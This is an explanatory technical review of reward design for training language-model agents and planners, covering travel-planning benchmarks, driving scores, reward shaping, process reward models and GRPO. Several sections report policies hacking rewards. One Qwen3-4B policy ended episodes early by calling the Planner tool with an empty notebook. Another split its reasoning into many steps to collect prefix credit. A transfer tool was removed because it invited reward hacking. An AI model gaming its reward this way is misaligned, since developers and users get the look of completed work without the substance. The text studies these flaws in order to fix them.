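### Planner-R1: five terms behind one gate

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, combined both kinds of score. Their policy searches the database and then writes the itinerary in a fixed data format, which lets a program check it directly. The reward is

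$$r = r_{\text{schema}}\big(\lambda_1 c_{\text{share}} + \lambda_2 u_{\text{share}} + \lambda_3 c_{\text{all}} + \lambda_4 u_{\text{all}} + \lambda_5 r_{\text{pass}}\big)$$

Here *c* refers to commonsense constraints and *u* to user constraints. The "share" terms lie between 0 and 1, and each "all" term is 1 only if the plan satisfies every constraint in its category. *r*_pass is 1 if the plan satisfies both categories. The first factor is a *gate*, a condition that a plan must meet before the other parts count, so the whole reward is zero if the itinerary isn't in the required format.

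Zhu and colleagues tried three sets of weights. The dense reward sets all five weights to 1. The category-level reward keeps only the last three terms, and the final-pass reward keeps only the last. Here is how they score five itineraries for a request with three user constraints:

| Itinerary | Dense | Category-level | Final pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks no rule | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Repeats one restaurant | 2.88 | 1 | 0 |
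| Exceeds the budget | 2.67 | 1 | 0 |
| Breaks two rules of each kind | 1.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Is in the wrong format | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The drop from the first row to the second is large because a plan with one repeated restaurant loses both the commonsense bonus and the final-pass bonus. Two of the three rewards penalize overspending no more than repeating a restaurant. The dense reward penalizes it slightly more, but only because the commonsense list is longer. Most travellers would probably mind overspending more than eating at the same restaurant twice.

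Zhu and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each on 180 requests using GRPO with eight rollouts per request, and repeated every run five times. The table gives the average final pass rate on the 1,000 test requests after 500 training steps, with 95% confidence intervals. In the last row, the reward changed from dense to category-level to final pass during training.

| Reward | 8B model | 32B model |
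|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Dense | 39.9% ± 4.3 | 42.3% ± 8.0 |
| Category-level | 13.3% ± 23.2 | 44.1% ± 9.4 |
| Final pass only | 0.0% | 44.3% ± 14.1 |
| All three in turn | 27.1% ± 12.6 | 47.0% ± 6.9 |

The 8B model collapsed in three of five runs with the category-level reward and in all five with the final-pass reward. The 32B model learned about equally well from every reward. With longer training on the dense reward, the 8B model reached 56.4% and the 32B model 56.9%. The smaller model got close to that level with about 3.5 times less computing power.

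OpenAI's GPT-5, without any training on these tasks, passed 21.2%. But it satisfied every user constraint in 71.1% of its plans, compared with 55.1% for the best 32B setting after 500 steps. The trained model did better on the commonsense rules, satisfying all of them in 78.5% of plans against GPT-5's 23.4%. Zhu and colleagues note that the agent isn't explicitly given these rules. A model can learn from rewards during training that a restaurant must not appear twice, but GPT-5 had no such training. So part of the trained model's higher pass rate comes from learning the checker's unstated rules, and a traveller might prefer GPT-5's plans.

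### Do all the weightings favour the same policy?

Zhu and colleagues state that all their weightings preserve the same optimal policy. This is true of a perfect policy. Every request has at least one solution, so a policy that always finds one earns 5, 3 or 1 every time, depending on the reward, and a policy that sometimes fails earns less under all three.

The claim doesn't extend to imperfect policies. Suppose a request has ten user constraints. One policy always satisfies every commonsense constraint and nine of the ten user constraints. With all weights at 1, it earns

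$$1 + 0.9 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2.9$$

and never produces a plan that passes. A second policy passes 40% of the time and otherwise earns nothing, for an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2.0. The dense reward prefers the policy that always fails. The second policy would have to pass more than 58% of the time to overtake it. TravelPlanner has only five kinds of user constraint, but the result is similar there. A policy that always misses one user constraint of four earns 2.75.

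The best pass rate in these experiments was 56.9%, so all the trained policies were in the range where the weights can change the ranking. Some methods of adding partial credit provably leave the best policy unchanged, but they require intermediate rewards of a special form, which these terms don't have.

It is less clear whether the weights did harm in practice. With the dense reward, the 32B model met all the user constraints in 56.4% of its plans, compared with 48.2% under the final-pass reward, but slightly fewer of its plans passed. This would be expected from a reward that scores each category separately, because the policy is rewarded for satisfying one category even when the plan fails the other. However, the confidence intervals overlap, so the pattern may be due to chance.

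### Why the smaller model collapsed

Zhu and colleagues conclude that smaller models depend more on dense rewards, but the models' starting success rates offer a simpler explanation for much of the result. The untrained 8B model delivered no well-formed plans on the test set, so under the final-pass reward nearly every group of eight rollouts would have scored all zeros and produced no update. The untrained 32B model passed 0.6% of the time. If every request had that success rate, about 4.7% of its groups would contain at least one success, which is eight or nine groups in each pass through the 180 requests. That seems to have been enough for the model to start learning.

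The category-level runs failed differently. They delivered well-formed plans 99.9% of the time and satisfied all the user constraints in 48.6% of them, slightly more than under the dense reward. The two successful runs can't account for that average alone, so the collapsed runs must also have met many user constraints. The collapsed runs failed on the commonsense rules. On average, the five runs satisfied all eight of these rules in only 30.2% of plans. Satisfying seven of the eight earns nothing under this reward, so a policy that always breaks one rule can keep earning the point for user constraints but gets no extra reward for being close to a second point.

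If the starting point matters more than size, a small model with a better start should be able to learn from the final-pass reward. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed the experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* to compare rewards, but it also tests this prediction. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 1,198 successful attempts by a larger model, then trained them with GRPO on 1,000 generated TravelPlanner requests. Their system, STAR, uses nearly the same rewards as Planner-R1. The table gives final pass rates on the test set.

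| Reward | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Dense | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Category-level | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Final pass only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| From dense to final pass | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

The 1.5B model didn't collapse under the final-pass reward, although it is less than a fifth the size of the model that collapsed in all of Zhu and colleagues' runs. Its starting success rate was 6.9%, so about 44% of its groups of eight would contain at least one success. The two studies used different base models and data, but the result fits the earlier finding that a policy can learn long plans from an outcome reward once it sometimes succeeds.

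Wu and colleagues instead advise moving from dense to final-pass rewards for small models and staying with dense rewards for larger ones, but differences of one or two points don't support different advice for different sizes. They call the final-pass reward suboptimal because it never came first, though it was 1.1 points behind the best reward at 1.5B and 1.9 points behind at 7B. Their results table gives no spread between training runs, and in Planner-R1 the confidence intervals for successful settings ranged from about 4 to 14 points on either side of the average.

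The number of constraints had a much clearer effect. A 3B model trained only on hard requests, which combine several user constraints, passed 25.9% of the test. The same model trained on an equal number of requests of mixed difficulty passed 49.9%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a model rarely satisfies every constraint of a hard request, so it has few successes to learn from.

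Dense rewards may also reduce a model's accuracy outside travel planning. After fine-tuning, the 7B model averaged 41.9% on seven sets of factual questions. Training with the dense reward lowered that average to 36.7%, while training with the category-level reward raised it to 42.9%. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to overly dense rewards, but the final-pass reward also lowered accuracy, to 38.7%, so density can't be the whole explanation.

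### The itinerary planned in a single call

Planner-R1's gate checks only the format. A gate that depends on the constraints themselves can badly mislead training. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem from early experiments that used TravelPlanner's original scoring rules as the reward. As the paper describes them, those rules check the "hard" constraints only if a plan satisfies every "easy" one.

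Their policy, based on Qwen3-4B, collapsed to the same short response in every rollout, even though its reward rose steadily on both training and test requests. The researchers discovered this when they read the rollouts.

In one example, the task was to plan a seven-day trip from Punta Gorda to three cities in Wisconsin on a budget of $5,700. In its reasoning, the policy listed sensible steps: search for flights, find accommodation in each city, look up restaurants, check travel times, and keep the total under the budget. But its first action was to call a tool named Planner with a one-sentence request for a seven-day itinerary, which ended the episode before it had taken any of those steps.

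In TravelPlanner's original design, the agent searches for information, saves it in a notebook, and calls Planner last. Planner receives only what is in the notebook, according to the instructions published by Xie and colleagues, so a policy that calls it first gives it no flights, hotels or restaurants to work with. Penaloza and colleagues found that calling Planner first still reliably earned a high reward when the policy worded the call in certain ways, and that nearly all of this reward came from easy constraints.

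Some of these constraints are easy to satisfy without research. An itinerary can invent all its restaurants and still pass the rule against repeating one, as long as the names differ. When GPT-4-Turbo had to collect its own information, only about a third of its plans stuck to information from the database, but more than 90% avoided repeating an attraction.

The gate made the shortcut attractive by hiding the rewards for doing more. In simplified form, with *e*ᵢ for the easy constraints and *h*ⱼ for the hard ones, the original reward was

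$$R = \sum_i e_i + \mathbf{1}[\text{all } e_i = 1]\sum_j h_j$$

Suppose the shortcut always satisfies five of the eight easy constraints, earning 5 points. A policy that does the research delivers no plan in 40% of its attempts, and in the rest it satisfies seven easy constraints and two hard ones. Because it misses one easy constraint, it gets no points for the hard ones, so it averages 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 points. Training then favours the shortcut, and as the policy does less research, it has fewer chances to find a plan that satisfies all eight easy constraints and so earns points for the hard ones.

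Without some gate, a policy could earn points for hard constraints by leaving things out of the plan. For example, an itinerary with no hotel and no flights costs nothing, so it would satisfy any budget, and it can't break a rule against flying.

Penaloza and colleagues kept this protection but split the gate up. The program now checks each hard constraint as soon as the plan satisfies the easy constraint that belongs to it. For example, it checks dietary requirements once the plan has a restaurant booking, whether or not the hotel is right:

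$$R = \sum_i e_i + \sum_j e_{i(j)}\,h_j$$

Here *i*(*j*) is the easy constraint paired with hard constraint *j*. In the example, the research now scores 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 points, more than the shortcut. The repair doesn't always work, because if the research failed half the time, it would score only 4.5, less than the shortcut. Some constraints also have no obvious partner. A budget, for example, depends on all the bookings at once.

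Planner-R1 didn't have this problem, perhaps because its policy has to write the itinerary itself and can't end an episode by handing an empty notebook to another tool. Its dense reward also counts user constraints before the plan satisfies every commonsense constraint. Penaloza and colleagues had a similar problem in τ-bench with a tool that transfers the customer to a human agent, and they removed it because it consistently led to reward hacking.

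### Penalties for failed actions

Cheng, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior2Trip*, use a reward with a format gate and a penalty. Their agent has to infer what a traveller likes from past clicks and bookings, and the program checks 32 constraints:

$$R = P_{\text{action}} + R_{\text{format}}\,(R_{\text{commonsense}} + R_{\text{preference}})$$

The penalty is −1 if any tool call returns an error and 0 otherwise. If each score in the brackets has a maximum of 1, one failed search halves the reward for a perfect itinerary, even if the agent corrected it at once. The penalty is clearly meant to encourage reliable tool use, but an agent can also avoid it by never calling a tool, so a policy that often makes errors early in training could raise its reward by searching less. A smaller penalty for each error would reduce this incentive.

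Some developers score itineraries with a language model instead of fixed rules. *DeepTravel* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that travel planning is open-ended and has no explicit correct answer. Its reward has two all-or-nothing stages. The first tests whether the trip is feasible, and the second tests whether its details match what the tools returned. DeepSeek-R1 judges both from written criteria. A judge model can cover conditions that are hard to program, but the policy can also learn to exploit it.

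### Driving: gates multiplied by an average

The path of a car has the same basic problem as an itinerary. A driver can usually pass a parked van a little earlier or later, and more or less widely. Older tests measured the distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took, and so penalized safe alternatives. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that scores the path by its consequences. A program simulates four seconds of driving while the other road users move as they did in the recording, and computes

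$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

PDMS stands for Predictive Driver Model Score, named after the rule-based planner that first used it. NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area. A zero in either factor makes the whole score zero.

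The other three terms can compensate for one another. EP is progress along the route, as a share of the progress a safe planner could make. TTC is 0 if the car would hit something within about a second at its current speed and direction. C is 0 if the acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) is too high. *Driving on Registers* (2026) also separates driving rules, where one failure brings the score to zero, from qualities such as comfort and progress, where compromise is acceptable.

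A second version of the benchmark adds gates for driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights, and changes the weighted average. According to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), progress and time to collision keep their weights of 5, while lane keeping and two comfort measures each have a weight of 2, for a total of 16. The following table compares the versions on five simple cases, assuming that lane keeping is perfect and that a jerky path fails both comfort measures.

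| Path | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full progress, safe and smooth | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full progress, but jerky | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Full progress, but too close to the car ahead | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Stays parked although the road is clear | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| One corner of the car leaves the road | 0 | 0 |

The gates work as intended in the last row. But tailgating and staying parked get the same score, because progress and time to collision have equal weights. Both also score higher in the second version, because its additional terms reward things they do well, such as lane keeping and comfort for the parked car.

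A gate can also be too coarse for training. A car that touches the edge of the road with one corner scores 0, the same as a car that drives into a crowd. If every path in a group fails a gate completely, they all score 0 and the policy learns nothing from that scene. TravelPlanner's final pass has the same problem.

NAVSIM took its weights from an existing planner and an earlier competition. It reports that weighting all the terms equally would have left the top three entries in its own competition unchanged. This shows that the ranking of those three finished systems was stable, but not that a policy trained on different weights would drive the same way, because training steers the policy towards whatever behaviour the weights favour. Developers can also calibrate weights against expert judgments, as the travel benchmark TripScore does.

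### From a test score to a training signal

NAVSIM began as a test, but developers soon used its score in training. *iPad* (2025) runs NAVSIM's simulation on the paths its model proposes during training and uses the results as the correct scores for those paths. *FlowR2A* (2026) builds rewards from the components of the NAVSIM score, and *CLOVER* (2026) uses the first version of the score as its main measure of a path's quality. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) uses the components to supervise a model that learns from several alternative paths for each scene, whereas ordinary imitation uses only the path the human drove.

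These systems use the score differently, and not all of them apply a policy update like GRPO's. But each depends on the same program to decide which alternatives are good, so an error in the program affects training as well as the final test.

*PlanWAM* (2026) describes progress as normalized within the set of proposed paths, a detail that matters more in training than in testing. If the standard comes from the proposals themselves, each path's score depends on the others, so a slow path gets a higher progress score among other slow paths than beside a fast and safe one.

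### Excusing what the human driver also did

The first version also produces false rejects. A good driver may cross a line to get around an obstacle, or the map may show the edge of the road in the wrong place. In such a scene, the program fails even the human's path. The second version therefore applies a filter to each part *m* of the score:

$$\text{filter}_m = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m(\text{human}) = 0\\ m(\text{agent}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

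If the human driver got 0 on one part of the score, the car gets full marks for that part. *CLOVER* explains that this is meant to reduce false penalties. The recorded human path is evidence that a rule doesn't fit the scene, and the car doesn't have to follow that path.

The filter is cruder than this aim requires, because it compares only the type of violation and ignores its size or cause. If one wheel of the human's car left the drivable area, the agent could drive entirely off the road in that scene and lose points only on other measures, such as collisions. The filter also applies only when the human scored exactly 0. A human path that touches a static object scores 0.5 for collisions, so an agent that makes similar contact is still penalized.

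*PlanWAM* reports that the filter covers every part of the score, including those in the weighted average. If a queue kept the human driver from making progress, the agent gets full marks for progress whatever it does. A narrower rule could excuse the agent's violation only if it was no worse than the human's, but the program would then have to measure how far each car left the road.

The benchmark's software also had an error in the filter. *DriveFuture* (2026) separates scores from before and after the official correction because they aren't comparable. A developer who trains on such a score therefore needs to record which version of the software produced each reward.

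## Giving partial credit along the way

A score such as the share of constraints satisfied gives partial credit once, when the plan is complete. A *step reward* gives points for individual actions while the plan is under way, for example one point each time the robot puts an object in the box. *Reward shaping* means adding intermediate rewards like this to make a rare final reward easier to learn from. It can speed up learning considerably, but the added points can also change which plan scores highest.

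### Why long plans need earlier rewards

If a plan takes *H* decisions with two options each, and only one sequence works, a policy that guesses succeeds on average once in 2^*H* attempts. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Save the Good Prefix* for a tree of reasoning steps with few correct paths. If only the final answer earns a reward, the number of attempts needed to learn a near-optimal policy grows at least as fast as 2^*H*/*H*, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the correct steps before the first error also earn a reward, it grows no faster than *H*. For 20 steps, these expressions are about 52,000 and 20. The gap is smaller for a policy that already succeeds sometimes, as in Pu and colleagues' experiments with outcome rewards.

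Failed attempts often contain correct steps that are worth keeping. In a sample of 3,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems, 88% began with at least one correct step, and on average 34% of the steps came before the first error. The researchers also had a model continue from the correct beginnings of its own failed solutions. On 8 of 30 competition problems, the model had failed 32 times from scratch but succeeded at least once when it continued from a correct beginning. Some of these successes may be due to extra attempts, since the model made 32 attempts from each beginning.

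### A bonus that the robot can collect nine times

Suppose the robot earns one point whenever it puts an object in the box. Plan R earns 2 points and finishes the task. But the robot could open the box, then repeatedly put the apple in and take it out. In 19 steps it can put the apple in nine times and earn 9 points without touching the cup. Even with a 5-point bonus for finishing the task, plan R would earn only 7.

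*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an early experiment with a simulated bicycle, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a policy for riding towards a goal but deducted nothing for riding away. The policy learned to ride in circles around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and a move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A move forward therefore gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the policy can go back and forth forever, gaining 1 point each time.

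*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that rewarding each milestone only once stops the points from accumulating but can still change which plan scores highest. Suppose a developer gives a robot one point the first time it looks in each of three drawers, because the cup is sometimes in one of them. A robot that can already see the cup still gains three points by opening them all.

### Paying for the change in progress

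Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of step reward that doesn't have this problem. The developer chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that gives every state a number, such as a measure of progress. A step from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 1, delay does not reduce the reward.

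For the apple and the cup, let Φ be the number of objects in the box and let γ be 1. Putting an object in earns +1 and taking it out earns −1. The 19-step plan puts the apple in nine times and takes it out eight times, so it earns 1 point, while Plan R still earns 2.

The same cancellation happens for any potential. Over a rollout of *T* steps, the discounted step rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

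The potential of each state between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. A loop begins and ends in the same state, so without a discount it earns zero.

Ng and colleagues proved that the best policy is the same with and without such a reward. In Klassen's account of the proof, adding the step rewards lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, Φ of the starting state, so the ranking of policies can't change. This is a stronger guarantee than Planner-R1's reward weights offer, because it also covers imperfect policies.

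If γ is below 1, the theorem holds only if the potential is bounded and the task either goes on indefinitely or ends in a state with zero potential. If γ is 1, every policy must eventually reach an end state that has zero potential and gives no further reward. Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021) note in *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* that no other kind of added reward can guarantee the same best policy unless the developer knows more about the task.

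Under these conditions any potential is safe, but some help much more than others. The ideal potential is the total reward that the best policy would still collect from each state. A developer who knew this would not need to train a policy, so in practice developers estimate Φ. In one of Klassen's examples, a robot crosses a grid where each move succeeds 80% of the time, and the potential is the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

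### The last state of a rollout

Training usually stops a rollout after a limited number of steps, and the last state can have any potential. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) explains that this breaks the guarantee, because the total then includes γ^*T*Φ(*s*_T), which depends on what the policy did.

Suppose finishing the task earns 1 point and Φ again counts the objects in the box. A policy that always puts the apple in and stops earns 1 point. Another policy finishes the task in 30% of its attempts and puts nothing in the box in the rest, so it averages 0.3 × (1 + 2) = 0.9 points, less than the policy that never finishes.

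The standard fix is to set the potential of the last state to zero, whatever that state is. The final step then cancels all the credit the policy has collected. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a developer who uses a learned potential must set this zero explicitly, since training won't produce it. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out a drawback of the fix, which is that if only reaching the goal earns reward, all rollouts that miss it end with the same total.

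The repaired shaping has no effect on GRPO in its usual form, where each rollout gets one total reward. All rollouts in a group start from the same state, so the repaired step rewards add −Φ(*s*₀) to each total, and subtracting the group mean removes it. Keeping the last state's potential gives a useful signal, but this is partial credit for the final state, with no guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

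Other training methods can make better use of the step rewards. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, learns to estimate each state's value, so it can credit an action for reaching a better state before the rollout ends.

Cancellation can slow down learning even there. In a small example from Schubert and colleagues, a robot has to reach a flag and grab it. If it reaches the flag and then wanders off, the credit and the deduction cancel, and the robot learns nothing from the rollout about which way to go. They therefore guarantee only that the policy ends up in the same final states, possibly by a different route. Their reward is 1 for every step at the goal and less than 1 elsewhere, with higher values for states close to the later points of a reference plan.

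In a test with a simulated robot pushing a box, some policies trained with this method succeeded consistently after about 300 attempts, whereas none did so with potential-based rewards or without shaping. The reference plan itself would have failed because the robot's movements were noisy. The method requires a discount factor close enough to 1, and the robot must keep earning points while it stays at the goal. If the episode ended on arrival, the robot could earn more by waiting nearby.

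### Carrying the guarantee over to language models

Developers who train language models often add a *process reward model*, a trained model that scores each step of an answer. It isn't a rule-based reward, but adding up its scores causes the same problem as paying for every legal action: more steps earn more points. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapted two corrections from earlier work on shaping. The simpler one, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), subtracts the rollout's average step score from each step:

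$$F'_t = F_t - \bar F$$

The corrected scores for the lines always add up to zero. Suppose each good line earns 1 point and a right answer earns another. Without the correction, 20 plausible lines with a wrong answer earn 20 points, while five good lines with a right answer earn 6. With the correction, the first case earns 0 and the second earns 1.

The other correction, ADOPS, lowers step scores in failed attempts and raises them in successful ones, but only as much as needed to keep failed attempts from outscoring successful ones.

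Forbes and colleagues applied these corrections to a published set of about 84,000 attempts at 5,750 questions, with each line labeled +1 or −1. For each question, they checked which attempts had the highest total. The table also includes Delta, an earlier correction.

| Step scores | Right answer, highest total | Right answer, lower total | Wrong answer, highest total | Wrong answer, lower total |
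|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| GRM | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

The 44.8% figure overstates the danger because it includes right answers that were outscored only by a longer right answer. The 3.2% figure is more worrying because, without a correction, 10.6% of the attempts had the highest total for their question, and nearly a third of those were wrong.

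The experiment shows that GRM and ADOPS remove the incentive to pad an answer, but not that they help a policy learn, because Forbes and colleagues report no training run. GRM has the same limitation as a potential that ends at zero. Its scores add up to zero, so they have no effect on a GRPO trainer that uses only each rollout's total. They can matter only if the trainer gives different steps different credit.

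### Best result first, then length

Developers usually prefer plans that meet more goals and, among plans that meet the same number, shorter ones. In *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) call a version of this the *natural order*, which ranks plans by the largest number of goals met at any one point along the way and then by length. This suits a search program, which can stop at the best state it has found.

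Shuhailo and colleagues call it "tricky" to design step rewards whose sum follows this order. The apple example shows that it's impossible if the reward for a step depends only on the states before and after it. The first time the robot puts the apple in the box, the best result so far rises from zero goals to one, so this step must earn a positive reward. If the robot takes the apple out and puts it in again, the best result is still one goal and the plan is longer, so the same step must now earn a negative reward. A rule based only on those two states can't give the same step a positive reward once and a negative reward later, with or without a discount.

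Subtracting points for each step doesn't solve the problem. If every step loses 0.6 points and every object placed earns 1, plan R scores 2 − 3 = −1, less than doing nothing. A smaller penalty has the same effect on a longer plan.

The reward therefore needs some memory. Shuhailo and colleagues propose one that counts the steps. If *o*(*s*) is the number of goals met in state *s*, step *t* earns

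$$R_t = o(s_{t+1})-o(s_t)+\frac{\delta}{t+2}-\frac{\delta}{t+1}$$

Without a discount, the total for a plan of *T* steps is *o*(*s*_T) − *o*(*s*₀) + δ/(*T*+1) − δ. If δ is smaller than the value of one goal, plan length can only break ties. This reward is presented as preserving the natural order, but the total depends on the last state rather than the best one. Plan C, which takes the apple out at the end, would get credit for one object although both were in the box a step earlier. Replacing *o* with the best number of goals so far would give exactly the natural order, though for a robot the last state is usually what matters.

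They then compared nine ways of rewarding a policy on problems from nine domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. They used PPO to train the policy, a small neural network that chose the next state. The table shows the average share of problems solved over three runs for five of the rewards.

| What earns the reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Goals met in the last state | 40.4% |
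| Each change in the number of goals met | 39.5% |
| Each new best number of goals met | 32.6% |
| Each change in goals met, with the step counter | 38.9% |
| Goals met in the last state, plus a potential based on estimated remaining cost | 41.6% |

The rewards in the top two rows have the same total apart from a constant, so similar results are expected. Policies trained with the potential solved the most problems, but their lead over those trained with the plain final reward was only 1.2 points, and they often produced much longer plans. The reward for each new best result follows the main criterion of the natural order most closely, yet it did worse than the other four. Policies trained with it solved 30.7% of delivery problems, while the others solved 70% or more. Perhaps this is because it gives no credit for regaining a goal that the policy has undone. Shuhailo and colleagues tested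 the policies on the training problems, so these results don't show how well the rewards would work on new ones.

### Reward machines

A *reward machine* is a more general way to make a reward depend on past events. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an automaton that changes state when certain events happen in the environment and outputs a reward that depends on the change. The policy takes both the machine's current state and the environment's as input.

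For the apple and the cup, the machine could have one state each for "box closed", "box open", "apple in", "cup in" and "both in". The robot could get one point each time the machine advances. If the robot takes the apple out and puts it in again, the machine doesn't advance, so the robot gets no more points.

The machine also determines which plans earn the reward. If a developer builds it from plan R alone, it does not register the cup until the apple is in the box. Training will then find the best policy for the machine, which may not be the best one for the task. Building the machine from a partial-order plan allows more orders, but if the robot has one gripper, no single partial order allows exactly the valid orders.

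Varricchione and colleagues therefore build the machine from all the partial-order plans for a goal. Their program takes a formal model of the task and works backwards from the goal. For each unmet precondition, it adds an action that achieves it. Where one action would undo what another needs, it constrains their order. It then goes back and tries every other choice. The resulting *maximally permissive reward machine* has a state for each way of beginning any of these plans. It subtracts 1 point per step until the policy reaches the goal, so it rewards speed but gives no credit for milestones.

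They prove that the best policy for this machine is at least as good, from every starting state, as the best policy for a machine built from one partial-order plan. That policy is at least as good as the best one for a machine built from a single sequence. This is because a policy that completes the task under a stricter machine can also complete it under a more permissive one.

By a further theorem, the best policy for the permissive machine is also the best for the task itself, provided the formal model is *adequate*. A model is adequate if it can express the goal and the best policy passes through the milestones of some plan in the model, in an order that the plan allows. If a robot could build a bridge out of grass but the model doesn't include grass, the guarantee fails.

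The experiments used a grid world similar to Minecraft. In one task, the policy had to collect either gold or a gem, which it could do by three partial-order plans or seven sequences. On one map, the gem was closer. The policy trained with the permissive machine took 60 steps, as did one whose machine allowed only the gem plan. The policy whose machine was built from the rope-bridge plan took 63 steps, and the one with the iron-bridge plan still couldn't complete the task after 10 million training steps.

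Policies learned more slowly with the permissive machine in every task, because they had more possibilities to explore. The number of plans can also grow exponentially with the number of actions. For six objects and a robot with one gripper, the machine needs more than 3,000 states. Varricchione and colleagues suggest using a varied sample of the plans instead, which would again leave out some valid ones.

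### How GRPO enlarges small credits

Developers often keep partial credit small so that it can't outweigh the reward for success. Under GRPO, this works only if at least one rollout in the group succeeds, because GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three rollouts earn 0.1, 0 and −0.1. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 0.082, so the best one gets an advantage of 1.22. If it had completed the task and earned 1 instead, its advantage would be 1.41. A reward ten times as large increases the advantage by only 15%. With Belcamino and colleagues' validator rewards, training can therefore reinforce a legal plan that achieves nothing almost as strongly as a valid one.

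This enlargement is partly why partial credit is useful. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends partial credit for groups whose rollouts would otherwise all get the same reward. But the formula enlarges trivial differences as much as important ones.

When rewards are only 0 or 1, the standard deviation in a group of eight is 0.33 if one rollout differs from the rest and 0.5 if the group splits evenly. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that the scaling therefore varies by a factor of at most 1.51. It can vary much more with fractional rewards.

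That paper trained models to recommend items, and one of its rewards was the share of people who had named an item. With 40 respondents, an item named by one person could get the same advantage as an item named by all 40 if it was the only hit in its group. The researchers describe this fortyfold enlargement as a worst case. In one run, training with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. Another model trained successfully once the researchers controlled the length of its lists.

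The division does more harm when the small differences are mostly noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved results when rewards were detailed but noisy, and made little difference when rewards were 0 or 1 for mathematics. A rule-based reward may have no random noise, but a difference of 0.02 for one extra action may be just as uninformative.

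Without dividing by each group's standard deviation, the best rollouts in the example score 0.1 and 0.7 above their group means, so success remains seven times as valuable as partial credit. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch of tasks also keeps this ratio. Bay and Yearick describe DAPO as dropping groups whose rewards have no spread. That would not help here, because rewards of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 do have some spread. But the best choice depends on the model. In the recommendation experiments, dividing by each group's standard deviation improved the results of a 2-billion-parameter model.

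### Splitting one step into many

A reward for every correct step before the first error depends on what counts as a step. In *Save the Good Prefix*, the policy numbered its own steps, and a process reward model looked for the first wrong one. A right answer earned 1. In a wrong answer, the text before the first error earned 0.5 and the rest earned nothing.

The policy learned to split its reasoning into many smaller steps. If a long step contains an error, all of its text counts as wrong. Splitting it into ten short steps puts most of that text in steps before the error, where it earns credit. The policy gained reward without reasoning any better, and its answers became long-winded.

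The researchers repaired the reward by leaving the last stretch before the error unrewarded. They made this stretch as long as the text of the problem, because that worked best in practice. Most of the extra steps then fell in the unrewarded part, and the number of steps dropped substantially. The table compares average accuracy on eight sets of mathematics problems under the repaired reward, an outcome reward and two other ways of giving partial credit.

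| Model | Outcome only | Outcome plus average step score | Credit for share of correct steps | Repaired prefix reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

The repaired reward beat the outcome reward by 1.4 to 1.9 points. The other two kinds of partial credit did worse than no partial credit in five of six comparisons.

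A robot with a fixed list of actions can add harmless actions before a mistake to raise its score, even though it can't split "put apple" into smaller steps. Suppose a rule scores a plan by the share of its actions that come before the first illegal one. Plan B, which never opens the box, scores 1/4 because the second of its four actions is illegal. If the robot first opens and closes a drawer five times, the plan scores 11/14.

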